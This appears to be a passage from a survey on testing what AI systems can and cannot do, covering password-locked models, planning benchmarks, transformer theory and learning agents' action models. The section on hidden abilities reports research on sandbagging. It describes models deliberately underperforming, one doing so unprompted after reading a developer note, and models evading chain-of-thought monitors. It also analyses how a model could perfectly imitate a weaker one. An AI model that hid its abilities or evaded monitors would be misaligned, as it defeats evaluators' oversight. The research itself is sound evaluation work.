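As with the river crossing, one setup in which the model reliably succeeds is enough to show that it has the ability. Evaluators still have to check that the model didn't cheat, guess or repeat a memorized answer, but they only need to examine a limited number of runs. To conclude from failures that the model lacks the ability, they have to consider setups that nobody has tried and check that the task wasn't defective.

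### Experiments with hidden abilities

The size of the elicitation gap is normally unknown, because nobody knows the model's best performance. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, got around this by training models to answer as well as they could if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. For coding, for example, a model with 7 billion parameters imitated one with 1 billion. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability by fine-tuning, without using the password. They measured how much they had recovered by comparing the result with the model's performance when given the password.

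| What the testers used | Result |
|---|---|
| **Good demonstrations of coding or math** | often one was enough to recover most of the ability |
| **Correct answers to multiple-choice questions** | it took a few hundred to recover most of the ability |
| **Good explanations of errors in code** | quick improvement, but a large gap remained |
| **Demonstrations by a mediocre model** | better than the mediocre model, but short of full ability, however many they used |
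| **Poor demonstrations and a way to grade answers** | most of the ability, if the demonstrations weren't too poor |

Training on one kind of problem also unlocked other kinds, even some locked with a different password. One demonstration is unlikely to teach a model to program, so the model could presumably program already.

These models are small and old, and some later methods of locking abilities were harder to undo. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) also tested "circuit-broken" models, whose training disrupts their internal processing on the locked task. According to the summary in *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026), prompting was enough to bring out the ability of both kinds of model on multiple-choice questions, but on a coding task only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken model. A tester who relied on prompts would have underestimated that model's coding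 ability.

Another approach is to damage the model slightly. Tice and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, added random noise to models' parameters. This normally makes a model worse. But if a model is *sandbagging* (deliberately underperforming), the noise may disrupt the sandbagging before it disrupts the ability. Mahran reports three versions of the experiment:

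- When an instruction told the models to underperform, noise raised their scores significantly in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark.
- In two password-locked models, noise raised the scores without the password. It made no appreciable improvement when the password was present.
- One model, Mistral Large, was told to do its best, but it found a developer's note that gave it a reason to do badly. It got 66.6% on 30 math problems, and 100% in two runs with noise.

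The third version is the closest to what people worry about, because nobody told the model to sandbag, but it also has the least evidence. Tice and colleagues caution that the effect may be weaker on harder tests, because noise may damage a fragile ability as quickly as it disrupts the sandbagging.

Evaluators can also look for sandbagging in the model's written reasoning. In *LLMs Can Covertly Sandbag on Capability Evaluations Against Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, Li, Phuong and Siegel (2025) told models to sandbag while another model monitored their reasoning for signs of it. According to Mahran's summary, the monitor missed 2–6% of successful sandbagging attempts when the models weren't told about it, and 16–36% when they were. The monitor therefore caught most of these attempts, but the models weren't told exactly what it was checking for.

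*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) gives several reasons not to rely too much on results like these. In the game it describes, a team of testers examined ten specially prepared models. Fine-tuning gave positive results, but password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag because of goals they developed in training. The testers explored several promising techniques only after the game, when they already knew which models were sandbagging. Ten models and one team are also too few to estimate how often sandbagging would go undetected.

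### What a perfect imitation would hide

In a single-author preprint, Mahran asks what an evaluator could find out if a model hid its abilities perfectly. The paper relies on one axiom, that an agent responds in the same way to any two inputs that look the same to it. Each agent therefore divides all possible inputs into groups whose members it can't tell apart. Mathematicians call this division a *partition*. One agent is *at least as sharp* as another if it can tell apart every pair of inputs that the other can.

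Two results follow:

- **Emulation from above:** an agent that is at least as sharp as its evaluator can ignore the extra differences it sees, and respond exactly as a less perceptive agent would.
- **Detection from below:** if the evaluator can tell two inputs apart and the agent can't, the agent has to respond to both in the same way. If they need different responses, it gets at least one wrong.

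Mahran illustrates this with a judge of math solutions. Each solution has a final answer from 0 to 9, and its reasoning is either valid or flawed, so there are 20 possible solutions. The judge looks only at the final answer. For each solution it presents, it accepts any reply that looks the same to it, meaning any solution with the same final answer. Consider three agents:

| Agent | What it can tell apart | Its reply | Result |
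|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | answers and reasoning | a valid solution with the same answer | passes |
| **Second** | answers only | a valid solution with the same answer | passes |
| **Third** | answers only, but it mistakes 8 for 3 | the same reply to 3 and 8 | fails on 3 or 8 |

The judge can't distinguish the first agent from the second, so passing the test shows only that an agent can assess reasoning at least as well as the judge. If the judge took failure as a sign of sandbagging, it would accuse the third agent, which is weak but honest, and clear the first, which may be hiding its ability to assess reasoning.

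A second judge who checks the reasoning would give the first agent a chance to show this ability. But the agent could keep replying with valid solutions to everything and fail exactly as the second agent does. In general, if a capable model behaves exactly like a weaker one, no behavioral test can distinguish them.

This last point hardly needs the theory, since identical behavior provides identical evidence. The theory does show when an exact imitation could exist, but not that a real model could produce one. To imitate a weaker programmer exactly, a model would need to know which problems that programmer gets wrong and what the wrong answers look like. Mahran acknowledges that computing the imitation is a separate ability, which the theory leaves out.

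Testing can fail to detect that an agent confuses two inputs. The evaluator has to test both inputs to detect the confusion, and it can't test every possible input. An agent that responds at random may also pass both tests by luck, although Mahran shows that the chance is at most 1 in 4 for each such pair, and at most 1 in 4ᵐ if the evaluator repeats both tests m times.

A more serious limit is that telling inputs apart is necessary for most tasks but far from sufficient. A program that copies its input can tell all inputs apart, even if it can't do anything useful with them. Language models can generally copy text from their prompts, so detection from below helps little in identifying what they can't do. They fail mostly because they can't work out the right response.

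### Can fine-tuning show that an ability is absent?

Mahran concludes that behavioral tests can't show that a model lacks an ability unless one assumes that the model cooperates. This matters when people argue that a system is safe because it can't do the harmful thing (an inability argument). A natural reply is to fine-tune the model, since Mahran's result about exact imitation concerns a fixed model and fine-tuning changes the model. If even good training on a task doesn't improve the model's performance, perhaps it had no hidden ability.

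Harding and Sharadin support part of this reasoning. They suggest that if a model needs only a little fine-tuning to succeed, compared with its original training, this is indirect evidence that it had the ability before. To get an upper bound, one has to reason in the other direction, from the failure of fine-tuning to the absence of the ability. That requires several assumptions:

- **The demonstrations are good enough, and the model can imitate them.** This is hardest to ensure for abilities that exceed those of the people who write the demonstrations.
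- **Training works on whatever is hiding the ability.** If testers train with rewards instead of demonstrations, the model has to produce some good answers for them to reward. A model that never produces any may keep its ability hidden.
- **The tasks in the test represent the ones that matter.** A model may fail on the test tasks and succeed on others.
- **Nobody will use much better tools or much more training.** Greenblatt and colleagues note that their kind of fine-tuning doesn't show what a model could do with tools or scaffolding, or after a very large training run that teaches it something new.

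Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments show what can happen when the first assumption fails. On the task of explaining errors in code, fine-tuning on good explanations improved the locked model, but its performance levelled off well below what it achieved with the password. They think the model probably couldn't imitate the explanations well, since it came much closer to its full performance when they used answers in the style it had learned. A tester without the password wouldn't have known that style and might have mistaken the lower score for the model's limit.

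Testers can partly check these assumptions by hiding a known ability in a similar model and seeing whether their fine-tuning recovers it. If it does, the method works on at least one kind of hidden ability. If it doesn't, then failing to find the ability in the original model is only weak evidence that the ability is absent. It is still uncertain whether fine-tuning would recover an ability as easily when a model hides it strategically as when researchers hid it.

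## What do cases with both a proof and a test result show?

When someone has written out all the rules of a task, we can prove what is possible in it and also test what an agent achieves. If the two results differ, we can usually find out which conclusion was wrong.

### The same puzzle in other words

Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, put together about 26,000 prompts that test how well language models plan. Many of them use *Blocksworld*, in which a hand rearranges blocks on a table. In one task, a red block stands on a blue one and a yellow block stands on an orange one. The goal is to have the orange block on the red one, and four actions are enough:

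1. Unstack the yellow block from the orange one.
2. Put down the yellow block.
3. Pick up the orange block.
4. Stack the orange block on the red one.

GPT-4's plan had six actions, because it also moved the red block to the table. The plan still counted as a success, because a program checks only that each action is possible at its point in the plan and that the plan reaches the goal.

PlanBench also includes versions of its tasks with different names. *Mystery Blocksworld*, for example, uses words that have nothing to do with blocks, as in this version from *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023):

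| Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|
| **Pick up a block** | attack an object |
| **Put down a block** | succumb |
| **Stack a block on another** | overcome |
| **Unstack a block from another** | feast |
| **The hand is holding the block** | "pain object" |
| **Nothing is on top of the block** | "province object" |

The prompt still lists every action's preconditions and effects. Anyone can translate a plan from one version into the other word by word, so the same tasks can be solved in both, with plans of the same length.

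The early scores varied greatly with the names used, however. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, used 600 tasks with three to five blocks, which take 2 to 16 actions to solve. The best ordinary language model, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of them with the usual names and 0.8% with the mystery names. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved 97.8% with the usual names, 52.8% with the mystery names and 37.3% when the names were random strings. Fast Downward, a classical planner (a program that searches an action model for a plan), solved all of them in about a quarter of a second each.

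In another test, GPT-4 also received the translation from the mystery names back to the usual ones. It solved only 10% of the tasks, even though it had solved about a third with the usual names and could have translated each task, solved it, and translated the plan back.

All 600 tasks have a plan in every version, so the existence of a plan poorly predicted whether these models would find one. Their scores with the usual names also poorly predicted their scores with other names.

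### Has the gap closed?

In the newest comparison, the best language model nearly matches the best classical planner. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, created 360 new tasks in eight domains, including Blocksworld, elevator control and planning for planetary rovers. They have since added Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from 2026. Each language model had one attempt at each task, without tools. The classical planners had 30 minutes per task, and the table shows the best of them, Scorpion Maidu.

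| | Solved with the usual names | Solved with random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1** | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| **GPT-5** | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| **Scorpion Maidu** | 234 | 234 | 0% |

These tasks are also much larger than the early ones. The Blocksworld tasks have between 5 and 477 blocks, and some need plans of more than a thousand steps. Several of the models' correct plans have over 200 steps, and one by GPT-5 has 1,729. But the totals combine tasks of all sizes, so they don't show how large a task each model can handle. Gemini 3.1 Pro and the planner Scorpion Maidu each left about a third of the tasks unsolved, though a planner that runs out of time hasn't proved that no plan exists.

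The gap also varies between domains. In Floortile, where robots paint a pattern on a floor, Gemini 3 Pro solved 26 tasks with the usual names and 13 with random strings. In Blocksworld, it solved 35 with the usual names and 39 with random strings. It attempted each task only once, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

Gemini 3.1 Pro can't have done so well mainly by recognizing familiar puzzles behind the strange names and remembering how to solve them. Corrêa and colleagues found some evidence of recognition in its written reasoning, which often identified four of the eight domains from their structure. But with random strings as names, the model solved seven fewer tasks in those four domains and also seven fewer in the four it never identified.

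Random strings may not be the hardest names, though. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested the reasoning model QwQ-32B on the same kind of Blocksworld tasks with many sets of names, and the model's accuracy ranged from 5% to 47%. It did worst when the names suggested reversible actions, such as "plant" and "harvest", or formed a coherent story about something else, such as a court case. With random strings, it recognized Blocksworld and needed much less reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro might lose more than 6% if it were tested with misleading names instead of random strings.

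Smaller models still depend heavily on names. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed a growing share of the actions and conditions in the same 40 Blocksworld tasks. Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model, solved 27 tasks with the usual names, 19 with half of them replaced, and 16 with all of them replaced. It never refused to answer, but produced more malformed or impossible actions.

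Debnath and colleagues also tried to predict the length of a task's shortest plan without finding the plan. The best method was a decades-old calculation that ignores everything the actions make false. Its estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.93 with the true lengths (1 would mean they put the tasks in the right order). But the calculation gives the same result whatever the names are, so it can't predict that Qwen will solve eleven fewer tasks after renaming. One can derive how hard a task is for a search program, but other things may make it hard for a language model.

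### Worse with more options

A second comparison involves a proof about two ways of taking the same test. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, gave language models 50 tasks described in ordinary English. In each attempt, a model either wrote out a complete plan or acted one step at a time, with the option of looking at the current state at any point. A program checked every action against a hidden action model and ended the attempt if an action's preconditions didn't hold.

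They proved that an agent acting step by step never has to do worse than it would in the other version of the test, where it writes a complete plan. It can first read the whole description, write such a plan, and then carry it out. They allowed enough steps for this.

Yet all four models did worse when they acted step by step than when they wrote out a complete plan. GPT-4o's best result fell from 78% of the solvable tasks to 40%. About two-thirds of the step-by-step attempts ended with an impossible action, and the agents had looked at the state before only 7% of their actions. Rarely looking at the state can't fully explain the drop, because a model that writes out a complete plan can't look at it at all. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suspect that the agents committed to actions before they had a complete plan.

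The proof correctly shows what an agent could do with the extra options, but the tested agents didn't use them that way. Those agents were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the smaller versions of both. None of them is a reasoning model, so newer agents may do better.

Ten of the 50 tasks had no solution. In one, a robot had to carry balls but could never free a gripper to pick one up. The models recognized that a task was impossible in only 32 of 360 attempts. o1-preview had done somewhat better in 2024, when Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati gave it 100 unsolvable Blocksworld tasks. It recognized 27 as unsolvable but wrote a full plan for 54.

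The models almost never made the opposite mistake, calling a solvable task impossible in only one of 1,440 attempts. This low rate doesn't show that they can tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones, because a program that always claims there is a plan would never make this mistake. A test of that ability needs some provably unsolvable tasks, and its scoring has to treat "there is no plan" as the right answer to them.

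### Crossings that nobody could make

*The Illusion of Thinking*, by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, shows what happens if the scoring doesn't do this. The researchers tested reasoning models from early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles: the river crossing with pairs, the Tower of Hanoi, a block puzzle and a checker-jumping puzzle. They made each puzzle harder by adding people or pieces. Each model had 25 attempts at each size, and a simulator checked every move.

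The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero on puzzles beyond a certain size. Near that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below the length limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities and that their reasoning might have a fundamental limit.

In the river puzzle, the boat had two seats for two or three pairs and three seats for larger groups, which made the puzzle unsolvable for six or more pairs. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) pointed out that the simulator scored every attempt at the unsolvable puzzles as a failure, so a model that correctly answered "this is impossible" would have got zero. The paper doesn't give an example of a model that did so, and the results on unsolvable tasks suggest that such answers may have been rare.

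Shojaee and colleagues left the puzzles with six or more pairs out of a revised version of their paper. They explain that larger groups need a boat with four seats, which changes the nature of the puzzle. They also reply that most of the models already failed with three pairs, who can cross in eleven moves. This is a good reply, because the proof of impossibility invalidates only the results for six or more pairs.

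The models' failure at such a small puzzle is surprising, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves. In the river puzzle, it typically made a mistake after about four moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web contains few examples of larger river crossings, so the models may have seen few in training. If so, familiarity with the puzzle affects performance here, as it does in Blocksworld.

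### The Tower of Hanoi

In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks, this takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves. Lawsen estimates that a model needs about ten tokens to write each move, and the models in the study could write at most about 64,000 tokens.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves |
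|---|---|---|
| **8** | 255 | 2,550 |
| **10** | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| **12** | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| **13** | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| **15** | 32,767 | 327,670 |

If this estimate is right, no model could have written out a solution for 13 or more disks, however good it was at solving the puzzle. The puzzle's action model doesn't include this limit because it covers only the preconditions for moving a disk, and the limit applies to writing out the answer. Shojaee and colleagues removed the results for more than 12 disks.

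The limit doesn't explain why the models began to fail at seven or eight disks. It seemed to in an earlier version of Lawsen's paper, where Lawsen assumed that the models repeated the whole list of moves at every step of their reasoning. Readers objected that they don't, and Lawsen corrected the calculation. Lawsen now argues that the models cut their answers short long before they have to, and cites an output in which a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.

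Shojaee and colleagues reply that the first wrong move usually comes early, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks and within the first 100 of about 1,000 moves with ten. If a model were only shortening its output, its list of moves would be correct but incomplete, so these failures seem to be real mistakes.

The sudden drop in accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because small errors add up. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time, independently of the others. It then solves the puzzle 73% of the time with five disks, 8% with eight, and almost never with ten, even though it is equally good at choosing each move. But accumulated errors can't fully explain the drop. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks, but got through more than 100 moves with ten. Shojaee and colleagues also reran the tests on DeepSeek-R1 without random token sampling,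 and it failed at about the same puzzle size as before.

Lawsen had the models write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, rather than list the moves themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 mostly succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. Lawsen admits that there were too few trials for firm conclusions. Shojaee and colleagues object to using programs at all, because solutions to these puzzles are well known and the models have probably seen them in training.

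The two tests seem to measure different abilities. The program shows that a model can state a method that works, and the list shows whether it can carry out the method by hand for hundreds of steps. Another experiment by Shojaee and colleagues supports this distinction. They included the method in the prompt, so the models only had to follow it, but they still failed at about the same sizes.

Lawsen also criticizes the instructions for the block puzzle, which require the smallest number of moves even though the simulator accepts any solution. Finding a nearly shortest solution is easy, but finding the shortest is NP-hard, so a model that followed the instructions may have been working on a harder problem than the one Shojaee and colleagues scored.

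### Programming tasks with missing information

A search program can check in a fraction of a second whether a river-crossing puzzle is solvable. Most tests of language models use tasks that have no complete action model, so people have to check whether they are solvable. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes one such check from 2026. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks in which a model has to fix a problem in real software and automated tests grade the fix.

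OpenAI picked out 138 tasks that its model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark) that made the tasks extremely difficult or impossible for any model or person to solve. In 35.5% of the reviewed tasks, the tests reject correct fixes that differ from the expected one in some detail. One task's tests, for example, fail unless the program contains a function named "get_annotation". In another 18.8%, the tests check things the task description doesn't mention. One task describes a single problem in a mathematical function, but its tests cover three, so models often fix the described problem and fail because of the other two.

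These tasks have a solution in the sense that the software's own programmers once wrote a fix that passes the tests. But a model given only the description is in the same position as the agent in front of two doors, because some program passes and the description doesn't show which one. To check whether a task is solvable, one therefore has to ask whether someone could solve it with the information the model gets.

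This audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed. Tasks with tests so lenient that wrong fixes pass would mostly be among the 362 outside the audit. OpenAI later reviewed another set of programming tasks, SWE-bench Pro, and estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% were broken.

### Transformers that answer at once

The proofs so far have been about tasks, but one can also try to derive what an agent can't do from a description of the agent. Most language models are *transformers*, neural networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens in parallel. A longer input increases the computation in each layer but doesn't add layers, so the number of consecutive stages stays the same.

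A transformer's fixed number of layers is no problem for some questions. If the input lists a thousand river crossings, one can find out how many people are on the right bank by adding the arrivals and subtracting the departures in any order. Order matters in a shell game, where a ball lies under one of five cups, somebody swaps two cups at a time, and the question is where the ball ends up. One can still save time by combining the swaps in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. This takes ten rounds for a thousand swaps and twenty for a million, so the number of rounds grows slowly with the number of swaps, while the number of layers stays the same.

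*Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarizes a theorem by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal about transformers with limited precision, where the number of digits grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Anything such a transformer can decide without intermediate steps can also be expressed as a logical formula built from phrases like "at some position", "at every position" and "at more than half of the positions". The formula is the same for inputs of any length.

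Computer scientists generally believe that no such formula exists for the shell game, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, every transformer that answers at once will get some shell games wrong. No test could establish this, because the claim covers every possible way of training the transformer.

However, a transformer can write out intermediate steps before it answers. It produces one token at a time, each based on the text so far. In the shell game, it can write down where the ball is after each swap, so each step requires only the last position and the next swap.

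Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that such intermediate steps let transformers solve more problems, and that the size of the gain depends on the number of steps. If the number of steps can grow polynomially with input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those that ordinary computer programs can solve in polynomial time.

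The first theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply to a model that writes out its reasoning. Someone who used it to argue that language models can't follow a long shell game would have left out the action of writing something down and reading it again, just as the solver forgot the bridge.

The second theorem also implies that, unless P equals PSPACE, no transformer with polynomially many steps can correctly decide in every case whether a plan exists, because Bylander's version of that problem is PSPACE-complete. The same limit applies to every other program that runs in polynomial time, and it concerns only the worst case. A language model can still solve as many practical tasks as the best classical planner, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

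The positive theorem shows only that a suitable transformer exists, not that training will produce one. In tests by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, asking GPT-4o to reason before it wrote a plan raised its score from 23 to 31 of the 40 solvable tasks, but doing the same with Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite lowered its score from 10 to 9. Neither difference was statistically significant, given how many comparisons they made. Corrêa and colleagues found a far larger improvement from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, which they think is probably due to GPT-5's training for reasoning. But the two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement comes from the intermediate steps.

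### The direction of each error

None of the proofs in these cases turned out to be wrong. The mistakes came from applying a proof to the wrong agent, which can make an agent look more or less able than it is, or from reading a failed test as a lack of ability, which always makes it look less able.

| Mistaken inference | Error about the agent's ability |
|---|---|
| **A plan exists, so the model will find it whatever the actions are called** | too high |
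| **Acting step by step never has to go worse, so agents will do at least as well that way** | too high |
| **Transformers can't solve a problem at once, so they can't solve it with written steps** | too low |
| **The model didn't get six pairs across in a boat for three, so it can't plan river crossings** | too low |
| **The model didn't list the moves for 15 disks, so it doesn't know how to solve the puzzle** | too low |
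| **The model's fix failed the tests, so it can't fix the problem in the description** | too low |

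## Can the action model be learned by testing the agent?

One can also combine the two methods by testing an agent to learn its action model, then deducing its abilities from that model. Researchers at Arizona State University, including Pulkit Verma and Siddharth Srivastava, have written programs that do this. The programs select the tests automatically, and the finished model also makes predictions about untested tasks.

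### Ruling out models one query at a time

Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2019), in *Asking the Right Questions*, describe a program that needs three things:

- **A vocabulary** of conditions that the user understands, such as "the hand is empty", each with a rule for checking whether it is true.
- **The names of the agent's actions**, without their preconditions or effects.
- **A simulator** in which the agent can act.

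A *query* consists of a starting state and a plan. The agent tries to carry out the plan in the simulator, and its answer is the number of steps it completed and the state it ended up in.

Before testing, many models could be right. An action may require a condition to be true, require it to be false, or not depend on it. It may also make the condition true, make it false, or leave it unchanged. Two of these nine combinations are redundant because the action would only bring about what it already requires, which leaves seven for each pair of action and condition. With five conditions and two actions, there are 7¹⁰ possible models, or about 280 million.

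Suppose we want to know whether "pick up" requires an empty hand. A red block is on the table with nothing on top of it. The three candidate models predict the following:

| | Hand empty | Hand holding a green block |
|---|---|---|
| **The hand must be empty** | picks up the red block | fails |
| **The hand must be full** | fails | picks up the red block |
| **The hand doesn't matter** | picks up the red block | picks up the red block |

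We start with an empty hand and the plan "pick up the red block". The agent completes one step, so the hand doesn't have to be full. Then we repeat the query with a green block in the hand. The agent completes no steps, so the only model left is the one that requires an empty hand.

We can learn from the failure only because we had already seen the agent succeed in an otherwise similar state. Without that comparison, we couldn't rule out other causes, such as a flat battery. So when an agent can't complete a plan, the program looks for a state in which the failed action works, and checks which differences between the two states matter.

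The program doesn't have to check all 280 million models individually. It starts with partial models that leave most conditions open, and rejecting one of these also rejects every complete model that extends it. To find a useful query, it looks for a plan for which two of the remaining models predict different results. Finding such a plan is itself a planning problem, so an ordinary planner can solve it. The program therefore uses deduction to choose its tests, and the results give it a model from which it can make further deductions.

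Verma and colleagues prove that the program always finishes, never discards a correct model, and returns only models that make the same predictions as the agent's true one. They tested it on agents that used hidden models from planning competitions:

| Domain | Conditions | Actions | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gripper** | 5 | 3 | 17 |
| **Blocksworld** | 9 | 4 | 48 |
| **Rovers** | 82 | 9 | 370 |
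| **Freecell** | 100 | 10 | 535 |

The method was also compared with FAMA, a program that learns from recordings of behavior and doesn't choose its own tests. FAMA sometimes got close to the right model sooner, but its accuracy kept rising and falling, so it was hard to know when to stop.

### When can a learner be certain?

In 2015 Thomas Bolander and Nina Gierasimczuk studied when observations are enough to determine what an action does, using two standards. An action is *finitely identifiable* if the learner can at some point announce the right model and be certain of it. It is *identifiable in the limit* if the learner's guess eventually becomes right and stays right, though the learner may never know that it is right.

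Deterministic actions, which have only one possible result in each state, are finitely identifiable. Nondeterministic actions are in general identifiable only in the limit. The proofs of both results assume that the learner can see the whole state and eventually observes everything the action can do.

If "pick up" always has the same result in the same state, trying it once in each state is enough to learn what it does. This takes a finite number of tests, because a finite vocabulary describes only finitely many states. But if the result can vary, a robot that has held on to the block a thousand times may still drop it the next time.

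A finite number of tests can prove that a deterministic agent cannot do something, as long as the vocabulary and the simulator are adequate. If the agent's behavior involves chance, failed tests can only make it less likely that the agent has the ability.

### Capabilities

In their work on video games, Verma and colleagues look for capabilities such as "defeat Ganon" instead of modeling single actions. Their program gives the agent random tasks and records what happens. Each change that the user's vocabulary can describe becomes a candidate capability, and the program tests under what conditions the agent can bring it about. The agent can't interpret the phrase "defeat Ganon", so in a query the program gives it two game states and asks it to get from the first to the second.

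They tried this in four games, with agents that searched for a route and agents that followed handwritten rules. The program almost always needed more queries for the rule-following agents, because many of the requested routes didn't fit their rules and the agents failed.

The descriptions also seem useful to people. In a study with 84 participants, some read descriptions of the agent's capabilities and others read descriptions of its keystrokes. Everyone then had to say how the agent could get from one pictured game state to another. Those who read about capabilities answered faster and got more answers right.

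The program's guarantees hold if the game is deterministic and the agent can move between any two game states that have the same description in the user's vocabulary. For example, the vocabulary doesn't include which way the player is facing, although the effects of some keystrokes depend on it. This is harmless because the player can turn around. It would be a problem if the vocabulary left out something permanent, such as a broken sword.

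Under these assumptions, the agent has every capability in the learned model. But the program is certain to find them all only if it can observe an unlimited amount of random behavior. The model is therefore stronger evidence that the agent has a capability than that it lacks one.

### Uncertain outcomes

*Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (Verma, Karia and Srivastava, 2023) extended the approach to actions that involve chance. In the paper's example, a café robot trying to pick up an item succeeds 70% of the time, loses its charge 20% of the time, and changes nothing 10% of the time. A query now contains a strategy instead of a fixed plan, and the agent follows it several times (five in the experiments). The program first works out which outcomes are possible, then estimates their probabilities by counting how often each one occurs.

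They tested this on five simulated agents: the café robot, a warehouse robot, a driving agent, a first-responder robot and an elevator controller. For all but the café robot, they also ran GLIB, a program that learns by having the agent pursue distant goals. Their program needed at most 4% as many samples as one version of GLIB to reach the accuracy at which that version levelled off. GLIB was slightly faster only for the warehouse robot, which has just two capabilities. The models also stayed accurate on problems with more objects than the one used for learning.

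### Agents built on language models

Bramblett, Karia and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities*, applied the idea to agents that use language models and vision-language models (which also accept images). Their algorithm, PCML, gives the agent something to achieve, such as "the kitchen is clean", and records the state in which the agent ends up. From these records it builds two models:

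- The *pessimistic model* makes predictions only for states in which the agent has already tried the task.
- The *optimistic model* also extends the observed patterns to untried states, unless the records contradict this.

If the two models differ on a state, PCML needs more data about that state. It searches for a series of tasks on which the models differ greatly, has the agent attempt the series 25 times, and updates both models.

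One test agent used GPT-4.1-mini to move around a 7 × 7 grid with locked doors, a key and lava. Another used Llama 3.1 8B to choose actions for a simulated robot with blocks on a table. Both language models are small and much less capable than the best current ones.

| Agent | Task | What PCML found |
|---|---|---|
| **Grid agent** | go to the northwest quarter | succeeds 10% of the time, and picks up a key and opens a door that it doesn't need |
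| **Grid agent** | get the key in the southwest quarter | succeeds 80% of the time from the northwest, but fails if it starts near the key |
| **Block robot** | put the green block on the yellow one | succeeds about 6% of the time, and picks up the whole tower 40% of the time |

The failure near the key is the most interesting result because, judging by an action model of the grid, starting there should be easier. A plan for fetching a nearby key is usually shorter than one for fetching it from across the grid.

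We can also use the learned model to make new predictions. Suppose the grid agent starts in the northwest and has to fetch the key and come back. If the 10% figure also applies when the agent returns from the southwest with the key, it will succeed about 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% of the time. But if carrying the key changes the agent's behavior, this calculation is wrong.

Bramblett and colleagues measured how far the models' predicted probabilities were from the agents' actual behavior. The error was about 60% lower for the grid agent and about 20% lower for the block robot than when tasks were chosen at random. They think the improvement was smaller for the robot because its behavior was so variable. A third agent, which used the vision-language model Phi-4-multimodal to stack blocks from pictures, was similarly erratic.

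An earlier version of PCML tried to learn general rules that apply to any object or place, but its predictions were poor. The grid agent could pick up the key from some quarters and not from others, even when the quarters were connected in the same way. As with the renamed blocks in PlanBench, a difference that is irrelevant to the task can greatly affect a language model's performance. Testing therefore has to cover more places, because success in one is weak evidence of success in another.

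PCML also guarantees that the two models are correct once they agree, provided that the vocabulary can express the agent's true model and the records already include every possible outcome of every task in every state. However, it is hard to know whether every outcome has occurred. If an agent has a 1% chance of breaking something each time it attempts a task, there is a 78% chance that it breaks nothing in 25 attempts. In that case, both models would agree that it can't break anything.

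The learned model also describes the agent with a particular prompt and set of tools. GPT-4.1-mini might do far better than its 10% success rate with a better prompt, so any deduction from that rate has the same elicitation gap.

### If the vocabulary or the simulator leaves something out

Suppose a robot can pick up a block only if its battery is charged, but the vocabulary has no term for the battery. The same query may then get different answers at different times. The deterministic program wouldn't detect this, because it saves each answer and reuses it if the query comes up again.

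PCML would model the difference as chance. If the battery was charged in half of the attempts, it would estimate that "pick up" works half the time. That is correct on average across the tests, but the action always works with a charged battery and never with a flat one. The grid agent may have a similar problem, because its vocabulary describes its position only by which quarter of the grid it is in. Its 80% success rate from the northwest may be an average of 100% from some squares and much lower rates from others.

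Verma and colleagues prove that, even with an incomplete vocabulary, every precondition and effect the 2023 program learns is real. The program may miss others, though, and these omissions can make a conclusion drawn from the model false, as with the oars and the drifting boat.

The simulator can cause the same problems. If a simulated river has no bridge, no query will reveal that the agent would use one. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that their method is vulnerable to errors in the simulator, and suggest verifying simulators formally. Verification would help with programming errors, but not with the omission of a bridge that the simulator's designers didn't know about.

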